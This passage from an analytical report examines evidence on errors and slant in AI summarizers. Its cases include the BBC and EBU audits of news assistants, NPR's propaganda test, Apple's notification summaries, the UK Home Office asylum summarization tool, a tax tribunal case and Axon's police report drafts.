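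The browsers also treated the two sides unequally. On average, they toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and 23% of those hostile to them. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers showed no significant difference between left and right. Xia and colleagues think the gap for Republicans may simply reflect how the articles expressed support or hostility. Their classifiers agreed with human labels on 80% of texts for ideological bias and 74% for fear, so the smaller differences in the study are uncertain.

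In the study by Alessa and colleagues, nearly 22% of summaries had a different sentiment from the source. Summaries of news interviews shifted between negative and neutral in both directions, while summaries of product reviews mostly lost some of the praise. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found that the tone of a review summary influenced what people thought of a product.

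A summary of a discussion can also distort how opinion is divided. Suppose 90 of 100 residents who comment on a planned road oppose it. "Some residents worry about noise, while others expect shorter journeys" is faithful to the comments, but a councillor who reads it will think opinion is evenly split. In an experiment with 144 people who read simulated online discussions, Govers, Sew and colleagues (*Narratives and Perspectives*, 2026) found that summaries of the arguments made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were. Showing the percentages for and against is one possible remedy, but it made participants more likely to adopt the majority view.

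### How human summaries compare

People also leave things out and simplify when they summarize. A tired social worker might forget to mention Mrs Hale's falls, and a press officer might describe a small trial as a breakthrough. If a summarizer replaces people who make these errors just as often, the errors are a weak reason to put the tool in a higher risk tier.

Scientists often generalize too. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already had a conclusion that the researchers classed as generalized, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. A summarizer therefore had little room to make the general science abstracts broader.

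Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other professionals. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did differ significantly, and their odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times those of the experts' summaries.

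Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The comparison also left out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts, and it set a high human standard, since most offices that buy a summarizer are not replacing a medical specialist with time to write carefully.

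The evidence on slant is more limited. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with summaries written by people. The models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission that affect how readers interpret an event, with elevated rates for science and public health. Xia and colleagues found that summaries were calmer, but they compared them with full articles, which have far more room for emotional language, so the two findings are compatible. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Rickman asked people to summarize the same texts, so it is unknown whether journalists or social workers would have been more even-handed.

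A summarizer and a team of people can produce different patterns of harm even at equal error rates. Twenty social workers have different habits, and some of their biases will cancel out across a borough. If the council gives all of them the same model, any bias in the model will affect every record in the same direction. But the council can test the model before anyone uses it. Rickman published his code, and a council that repeated his comparison could reject Gemma and choose Llama 3, which would be much quicker than changing how 20 people write.

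## Broadcasters' audits of AI answers about the news

The best-known figures on how AI handles the news come from two 2025 studies by public broadcasters. Journalists found serious faults in 51% of the answers they checked for the first study and 45% for the second. Critics of AI summaries often quote these figures, but the broadcasters tested assistants that search the web, choose sources and answer a question, so summarizing was only part of the task.

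The EU AI Act classes almost no news assistants as high-risk, although many people use them. The Reuters Institute's yearly survey found that 7% of people got news from AI assistants in 2025. By 2026 the share was 10%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### The BBC's study of February 2025

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, mostly in their paid versions. It asked them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these companies from its websites but lifted the block for the study, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*. BBC journalists who knew the topics then rated 362 answers on criteria that included accuracy, attribution, impartiality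 and context.

They found a significant issue in 51% of the answers and some issue in 91%. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers, and Perplexity did best, with just over 40%.

Two narrower results are more relevant to summarizing. Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses* reports that 19% of answers citing BBC content introduced a factual error, such as a wrong number or date, and that 13% of quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered by the assistant or did not appear in the article. The 13% figure is based on only eight faulty quotations.

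Some of the errors could have affected what readers did. Gemini wrote that Britain's National Health Service advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, but the service recommends vaping as a way to quit. Other errors slanted the news. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited the BBC when they called the proposed limits on assisted dying in Britain "strict". The word came from the member of parliament who introduced the bill, and both answers left out the opponents the BBC had also quoted.

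### Thirty questions for 22 broadcasters

The BBC then repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two organisations in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the method in detail.

All the organisations used 30 core questions based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The project team chose questions that as many of the broadcasters as possible had covered, and did not try to trick the assistants. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible" (NPR is the American public radio network).

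The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. This time they used the free versions with default settings, because most people use those. ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o, and Gemini's used 2.5 Flash.

In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions. They did not know which assistant had written each one. They judged five things:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts and any direct quotations were right.
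- **Sourcing:** whether the sources supported the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the answer kept the two apart.
- **Editorialization:** whether the assistant added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster.
- **Context:** whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer.

For each criterion, the journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and a minor one counted as "some issues". The journalists judged each of the other criteria separately in the same way, so an answer with no links had a significant sourcing issue even if every statement in it was true.

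### Results by assistant, question and broadcaster

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

The four assistants differed much more in sourcing than in accuracy. This table gives the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues:

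| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini came last overall but had the fewest serious factual errors outside quotations. It ranked last mostly because of its sourcing. It linked to no specific article or page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, typically a phrase like "according to Radio France" with no link or a link to somewhere else. Gemini produced 483 of the 848 serious sourcing faults in the study. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers would have had a significant issue.

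Among answers that contained quotations, 20% of Gemini's had a significant fault in them, compared with 4% of Copilot's. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the answer included three quotations. Two did not appear in the sources it cited, and Perplexity had reworded the third.

The error rate also depended on the question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did well on simple facts but badly on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and subjects where fact and opinion are hard to separate. A low-tier label for "news assistants" therefore covers questions whose error rates differ fivefold.

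The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of the answers it evaluated and significant accuracy problems in 29% (*AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals*, 2025). The assistants may work less well in some languages, and some groups of journalists may have been stricter than others. Each evaluation covered only about 120 core answers, which is too few to separate these explanations.

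### Comparing the two rounds

It is tempting to conclude that the assistants improved from 51% to 45%, but the first figure comes from the BBC alone and the second from all 22 broadcasters. The EBU compared only the BBC's own ratings, of 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second:

| Significant issues in BBC ratings | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% |
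| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall drop is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be, given the number of answers. That fall came mainly from Gemini, whose rate went from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

For the second round, the organisers had to settle the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which made the test easier. The switch from paid to free versions of the assistants may have made it harder. The assistants probably improved over those six months, but the improvement was clearer in how they handled opinions than in how often they got facts right.

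### Searching, selecting, summarizing and answering

An assistant that answers a news question searches for material, selects sources, condenses them, and writes a reply with citations. A summarizer in the narrow sense only condenses a text that someone else has chosen. A search engine mainly searches. CJR's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* points out that it sends people to news websites, whereas AI search tools repackage the news themselves.

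The second study contains failures at every step:

| Step | What the assistant did | Could a tool that only summarizes a given article do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had nothing on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it | No |
| Selecting | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006 | Only if the user supplied the old article |
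| Summarizing | ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration, when its source said they had done so during his appeal | Yes |
| Answering | Perplexity found no report by the Georgian broadcaster GPB of a Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and concluded that according to GPB he had not made one | Unlikely, since nobody has asked it a question |
| Citing | Gemini credited its account of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC | Unlikely, since there is only one source |

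The murder case concerned Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his conviction. The journalist who rated the answer thought it was unfair to the police and would have led to a complaint if the BBC had published it. Every element of the sentence was in the BBC article; only the order of events was wrong.

In another summarizing error, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Using the wrong total would give readers nearly the opposite impression of how often climate change had intensified the events studied.

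Some errors are hard to trace to a particular step. In late May 2025, several assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. They may have answered from their training or relied on an old page. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it evidently had the right information and failed to use it.

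The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had offered an explanation when the correct answer was that nobody knew. There is less need to guess when summarizing an article, because the summary only has to cover what the article says.

Among answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation. This is the closest figure to a summarization error rate, though the EBU gives it less prominence. It includes some answers that named a broadcaster without linking to any article, and in those cases it is unclear whether the assistant had read one. It leaves out serious omissions, which the journalists counted under context, and errors in material from other publishers. Still, 15% is a better starting point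 than 45% for estimating how often an assistant distorts the articles it uses.

Xia and colleagues found that browsers' summaries of single political articles were broadly accurate. This is consistent with many of the problems the broadcasters found having arisen outside the summarizing step, although newer models and different criteria may also explain the difference in results.

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) isolated how language models select sources by fixing the search results in advance. Six models used these results to answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. In some runs, the model also received a short note about the user, like those that assistants save from earlier conversations. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made the model 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite that publisher among its first three sources. A note that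 the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points.

Two people who ask the same question can therefore get answers based on different sources, even when the search returns the same pages for both. An auditor who checks only whether each summary is faithful to its sources would miss this, because both answers could pass.

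### Limits of the 45% figure

The EBU's press release for the second study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), put the rate of misrepresentation at 45%. That wording overstates the finding, because many of the faults counted were missing or unhelpful links, and an answer without a link does not necessarily misrepresent anything.

Sourcing faults still do some harm. A reader without a link cannot check the claim, and a broadcaster can lose trust over a statement it never made. But only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links they get, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

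The instruction at the start of each prompt may have caused some of these faults. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to "Use NPR sources where possible" by writing that it was drawing on NPR, without finding any NPR articles. Ordinary users seldom give such an instruction, so the share of Gemini answers with false or uncheckable claims about sources may be lower in normal use than the 54% found here. The instruction had a legitimate purpose, to show the broadcasters how assistants treat their work.

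The raters also worked for the organisations whose content the AI answers used. Public broadcasters want payment for their journalism, more control over how AI companies use it, and stricter regulation. CBC/Radio-Canada, one of the participants, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A journalist may be quick to call a clumsy sentence a significant issue when it is attributed to her employer.

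The organisers took sensible precautions against this. They hid the names of the assistants, gave all the journalists the same definitions and examples, and had project teams check the evidence for every significant issue. The published examples are specific enough for outsiders to judge, and most are plainly errors. However, the EBU doesn't report how often two journalists assessing the same answer agreed, and agreement on this kind of judgement can be low, as it was among FaithBench's specialist annotators.

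A larger gap is that nobody applied the same five criteria to answers written by journalists, encyclopedia entries or the first page of search results. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations make errors of this type, but adds that they have procedures for correcting them. Some human writing would also fail a test this strict, so it is difficult to interpret the 81% of answers that had some issue. The 20% with serious accuracy problems is easier to interpret, because few editors would accept such problems in one article out of five.

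Other features of the study probably made the assistants look better than they are in daily use. The questions were mostly about major stories that the broadcasters had covered well, and the broadcasters had lifted their blocks on AI companies. Questions about local news or a story from the past hour would be harder.

The companies' public replies did not address these points. OpenAI told the BBC, in a statement about the first study that DW quoted, that ChatGPT helps users discover "quality content" through summaries, quotes and links, but it did not dispute particular errors. When the second study came out, Reuters asked all the companies for comment, according to The News's article *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

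The models tested are now several generations old. The EBU hoped to repeat the study regularly but does not appear to have published another round by early December 2026. When the EBU called for stricter rules at a United Nations event in July 2026, Advanced Television's report cited the figures from October 2025.

### Search summaries and chatbots on state propaganda

NPR, which had taken part in the second study, ran a different kind of test in 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the results. The two organisations chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true.

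In June 2026, for instance, Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six chatbots rejected the premise, as did the summary at the top of Google's search results.

An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". NPR checked only the central claims, so the test measured whether an answer was true in substance, not whether it was faithful to sources.

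The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results debunked them more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries usually debunked them, Microsoft Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

Unlike the broadcasters' studies, this test compared AI answers with a baseline, the ordinary links on the first page of four search engines. NPR counted a failure when the only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically. Chatbots left users with only the false story less often than these links did, and AI summaries did so more often. Replacing a page of links with a chatbot's answer may therefore have left people better informed on these questions, while replacing it with an AI summary may have left them worse informed.

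The comparison used only 30 questions, and Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of them, so its poor result rests on 14 summaries at most. The questions also concerned deliberate deception, which is a small part of what people look up.

NPR does not establish why the summaries did worse. Perhaps they follow the search results closely, while chatbot answers more often include comments on whether a source is credible. When ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, its answer included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Microsoft defended its answers by saying they were grounded in search results, but if those results repeat a false story, a faithful summary will repeat it too.

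A caveat can also appear too late in an answer to help. Meta AI treated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a real article in the magazine *Le Point*, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count the answer as a debunking.

Google disagreed with the method, arguing that the questions were rare and unrepresentative and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism and said it continuously fixes the answers that users flag. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing summaries for the failed queries that NPR had sent it, which removes those errors but does little to prevent similar errors about future false stories.

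NPR also describes a study at Washington University in St. Louis of individual claims in Google's summaries. About one claim in nine had no support in the sources the summary cited. Only a small fraction of these were fabrications, and the rest lacked a citation. As with Gemini in the broadcasters' study, counting unsupported claims as false would greatly overstate the number of false claims.

### Apple's notification summaries

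Apple's summaries of news alerts are a cleaner test of summarizing, because the product only summarized, without answering questions or searching for information. When several notifications from one app accumulated on an iPhone, a small language model on the phone condensed them into a line or two.

In December 2024, within days of its launch in Britain, Apple Intelligence condensed three BBC News alerts into a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. He was in custody, accused of murdering the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. A few weeks earlier, a summary of *New York Times* alerts had read "Netanyahu arrested", but the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

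In January 2025 the feature summarized a BBC alert for readers as news that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before he played in the final. He won that evening, but the summary still misrepresented the alert.

These errors plainly contradicted the source text or added to it, and none of them can be blamed on a bad search or a poor choice of source. The texts were very short, which left little that could be cut safely. A news alert is already a summary, and dropping the word "warrant" changes the story. The false sentences also appeared beside the BBC's name and logo, so readers had good reason to think that BBC journalists had written them.

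Only a handful of errors are known, from a feature that processed a very large number of notifications. They show that a tool that only summarizes can invent serious news, but Apple published no error rate, so we don't know how often this happens. The harm in each case was also modest. Readers could open the original alert, and the false reports mostly damaged the BBC's reputation and briefly misled people.

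The BBC complained to Apple, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on it to remove the feature. On 6 January 2025 Apple promised an update that would make it clearer when a text was a summary, which would have left readers to find the errors themselves. Ten days later Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and the change reached all users that month. Later in 2025 it brought them back for people who choose to turn them on, with a warning that summarizing may change the meaning of a headline.

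Throughout this time, Apple kept summarizing notifications from other kinds of apps, such as messages, and merely italicized the text. The model and the task were the same for a friend's messages as for a BBC alert. Apple in effect moved one use of its summarizer into a stricter tier because of the texts' subject and whose name appeared on them.

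## Summaries of asylum, court and police files

The Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims in Britain, uses AI to summarize applicants' interviews for the official handling the case. It does not show applicants the summaries, so they cannot compare them with what they said. Apple's mistakes became public through such comparisons, because anyone with an iPhone could check a summary against the alert.

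The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer, into a short document. It runs on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. Britain is outside the EU, where the European Commission's draft guidelines would exempt neutral summaries of asylum interviews from the high-risk class.

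Small errors can matter in these summaries because officials often judge credibility by comparing what an applicant said at different times. Suppose an applicant says that police came "the winter after my father died", and the summary gives the date as January 2021. If an earlier form says December 2020, the official may see a contradiction that the applicant never made.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried the tool in two decision-making offices over two eight-week phases, the first in May and June 2024 and the second in September and October. Sixty officials used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 in each phase worked without them. They logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

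The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The officials recorded their own times, and the department chose the two offices because they were available, so the saving could differ elsewhere.

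Specialists read every summary before the officials did. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead in the usual way.

Most users liked the summaries that remained. In a survey after the first phase, which only 26 people answered, 77% agreed that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using the tool. But only 42% felt that the summary gave the right amount of information, and 23% (six officials) were not fully confident in what it contained. The second survey had six responses, and the Home Office left it out of the analysis.

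The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials told the evaluators that they saved little time because, without references, they had to search the transcript for anything they wanted to confirm. References would also make hallucinations easier to catch, though they would not help officials notice omissions.

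### Why the pilot found no effect on decisions

The Home Office also checked a sample of the decisions using its normal quality scoring. About the same proportion passed in both groups, and the reviewers attributed none of the failures to the tool. The department concluded that the summaries had not affected the quality of decisions.

However, the officials had never seen the 9% of summaries that the specialists considered faulty. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a full human check of its output. It shows roughly what happens when officials receive summaries that a specialist has already approved, but provides very little evidence of what they would do with a faulty one.

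The pilot was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose that about half of all decisions meet the department's standard, which is close to what inspectors later found. Even if the reviewers had scored every one of the 429 logged cases, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would have been

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 334 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points. A tool that spoiled one decision in 20 could easily have gone unnoticed, as could one that improved as many. The reviewers scored only some of the cases, which makes the real margin wider.

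The department also looked for bias and found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test other characteristics fully. In interviews, officials denied that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people often misjudge what has influenced them.

The Home Office was fairly open about these limits. It called the findings indicative and recommended fixing the tool's known faults before a full launch, monitoring it closely in the early stages and evaluating it again afterwards.

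### Checks since the launch

On 10 April 2026, before the tool went into operation on 27 April, a member of parliament asked about the error rates of the department's asylum tools. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer from the minister then responsible, gave the pilot's figure of 9%.

Another question was how the department would prevent caseworkers from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. In a reply dated 28 April, Norris wrote that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not describe any check of the summaries before use. Specialists had tested the companion tool, which searches policy documents, and staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The same approach was still "being set out" for the summarizer, which was already in use.

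Specialists then began to sample the summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the results from freedom of information replies. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed the first review and 45 failed. Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

| | 2024 pilot | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All of them, before use | 203 |
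| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% of the sample at the second |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a consistency score of 2 or below |

If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28% for the first review and between about 11% and 20% for the second. The lower end of the second range is not far from the pilot's 9%. The grounds for failure also changed, and a summary can now fail for being unhelpful even if it is entirely accurate. It is therefore not certain that the tool has become less accurate, but there is no sign that it has improved.

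The new form is less strict about omissions than the pilot, in which missing information was enough to remove a summary. One of the form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. Specialists may still reject a summary with a serious gap as not useful, but the form doesn't require them to.

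Open Rights Group calculated that the specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, this assumes 70,000 cases in four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and some of those cases may not have had a summary.

A random sample of 203 summaries gives almost the same precision whether it comes from 10,000 or 70,000, so the low percentage checked has little effect on the error estimate. But checking so few does little to protect applicants, because nearly all the faulty summaries stay in circulation. If the tool wrote only 20,000 summaries in those months and 15% were unfit for use, about 3,000 unfit summaries went to officials.

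According to Illingworth, officials sent only seven reports to the inbox in four months. Busy people seldom report faults voluntarily, so there may have been more than seven bad summaries, and the department cannot rely on the inbox to find them.

The department probably cannot go back to the pilot's system of full specialist checks and still save time. To find omissions, a specialist has to read the transcript as well as the summary, and officials without the tool needed about 72 minutes to review a transcript. Even a specialist who worked twice as fast would spend longer on the check than the 23 minutes the official saves. The pilot's time saving did not include the specialists' work.

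### Whether officials still read the transcript

The Home Office's main defence is that officials must still read all the evidence and that the tool cannot decide a claim. If officials do read the whole transcript carefully, a faulty summary can do only limited damage, because they will come across any fact it left out.

Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This objection is good but slightly overstated, because a reader who already knows the outline of a story can follow the full version faster. The department also describes the summary partly as a way for officials to refamiliarise themselves with a case.

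An official who interviewed the applicant may notice that the summary is wrong, but a colleague who takes over the file has only the documents. In a survey of 252 decision-makers for *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same official interviews the applicant and decides the claim. Handovers are probably still common, since 42% of decision-makers left in the year or so to May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job.

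Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, gathered his evidence in 2025, when only six of the 252 had used the summarizer. His report therefore describes the conditions into which the Home Office introduced the tool and not its effects:

- 84% of the decision-makers thought that senior managers put quantity first, and 2% thought they put quality first.
- The department raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main offices was meeting its quality target.
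- The inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and its target was 75%.

Officials under this pressure have a strong reason to rely on the summary instead of the transcript. The department's quality framework includes a check on whether an official considered all the documents, but its target is to sample only 2% of decisions. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) adds that officials do not have to verify the summary against the transcript. An official can therefore follow the rule to read everything without comparing the two.

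The inspection findings are also the best argument for the tool. Reviewers rated 6% of sampled decisions made without the tool as unsatisfactory and probably wrong, and another 40% as unsatisfactory but probably right in outcome. Human work on these files was already unreliable, and an extra 23 minutes could improve it if officials spent the time on the evidence. If managers raise the targets again, officials will spend the time deciding more cases.

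Some problems start in the interview, before anything is summarized. Inspectors found that some officials asked applicants to keep their answers short or failed to explore important facts. Even a faithful summary of such an interview would be incomplete, and its tidy format may make the gaps harder to see.

### The legal dispute

In March 2026, the campaigners published an opinion by three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, as Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). It covers both the summarizer and the policy search tool. The barristers concluded that parts of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out their main arguments:

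- **Fairness.** Applicants have a right to know that officials use AI on their claims, and to see the summary so that they can correct it.
- **Relevant evidence.** An official who relies on the summary may overlook something that the law requires him or her to consider.
- **Errors of fact.** A wrong summary can lead to a decision that rests on a material mistake.
- **Duty to investigate.** The department may have had to find out more about the tools' accuracy and bias before using them.
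- **Equality and data protection.** Interviews contain sensitive facts about religion, politics and sexuality, and the department has not published its assessment of the tools' effect on different groups.

The second and third arguments depend on whether officials read the transcript properly. If they do, as the Home Office insists, the summary's errors should not affect the decision. The department also says it has completed equality assessments that show it complied with the law, but outsiders cannot verify this without seeing them.

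The argument from fairness is harder to answer because it does not require proof that any particular summary was wrong. Applicants are best placed to spot errors in accounts of their own lives. The Home Office could reply that they may already correct the interview record, which is the actual evidence, but that is persuasive only if the official decides from the record. Illingworth reports that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI.

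A campaign group commissioned the legal opinion, and no court appears to have ruled on the tool as of early December 2026. The Home Office also does not appear to have published the fuller evaluation it recommended in 2025. It has no plans for an independent audit, saying the tools are still at an early stage.

The campaigners' investigation of October 2026 is the fullest account of the tool in use, though some of its claims go too far. It reports a complete lack of quality assurance, yet it also gives the results of the specialists' sampling. According to EIN, the investigation found that the department made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Those figures cast doubt on ministers' claims of efficiency, but they do not show that the summarizer slowed decisions, because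 staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect the pace.

The companion search tool answers questions using the Home Office's notes on conditions in each country, which are themselves summaries of other sources. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that officials who use the tool are reading summaries of summaries. If the notes omit a limit or exception, the tool's answers will omit it too. EIN reports that testing of the tool has stopped.

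A tribunal case in July 2026 concerned a Moroccan woman whom the Home Office had refused asylum. She said she had fled a forced marriage and a violent husband. The refusal letter cited a country note from July 2021 as evidence that Morocco could protect her. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office’s alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports that the judge found the note did not exist and questioned whether the department had used AI. There is no evidence that either approved tool was responsible. Tuckett's inspectors had already found officials using Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews without permission.

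The invented note was discovered because the refusal letter named it and someone could look for it. When a summary omits part of an interview, the letter contains nothing comparable to look for. The applicant would have to infer from the reasons for refusal that the official had overlooked part of the interview, and would still not know that a summary was the cause.

### A tax judge's use of summaries

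The best-documented judicial use in Britain is *VP Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 decision of the First-tier Tribunal's tax chamber on a request for documents in a dispute with the tax authority. The judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed in the decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize the papers. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, had satisfied himself that they were accurate, and had not used AI for legal research. This is consistent with the judiciary's guidance, which accepts using AI to summarize but warns against using it for research.

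McNall also explained why the case suited the method. It concerned a point of procedure, he decided it without a hearing, and everything he needed was in the written submissions. He did not have to judge whether anyone was telling the truth.

Asylum interviews differ on nearly all of these points. They consist of oral testimony, the applicant's honesty is often the central issue, and a wrong decision can send someone back to danger. In the tax case, both sides also had the papers and learned from the decision that the judge had used AI, so either could have checked his account of their arguments against what they had written. Risk tiers based on task would still put the two summarizers in the same tier.

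The tax decision contains no measurements of time saved or errors in the summaries, and one judge's assurance is weak evidence of how other judges would use them. According to Illingworth, however, the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have each entered their own summarizing tool in the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office has not registered its asylum tools and says it is completing the records retrospectively.

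### Police reports from body-camera audio

American police forces use a kind of summarizer that writes new reports instead of condensing existing files. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report. The officer fills in the gaps the software leaves, edits the text and signs it. Because the software works from speech, it can miss anything nobody said aloud, such as a gesture or an object on a table.

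The main reason to buy such a product is to save officers time. Adams, Barter and colleagues tested whether it does in *No man's hand* (2024), a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports in a medium-sized American department. AI assistance did not significantly change how long officers took to write a report. Another analysis of about 6,000 reports over 12 months gave the same result. Correcting the drafts may have taken up the time officers saved on typing, but the trial did not establish this. It also did not measure accuracy.

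Prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges, and defence lawyers use them to question the officer in court, so errors can have serious consequences. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. It had seen one that was otherwise good but mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The prosecutors worried that officers would sign reports containing such errors as their own sworn accounts.

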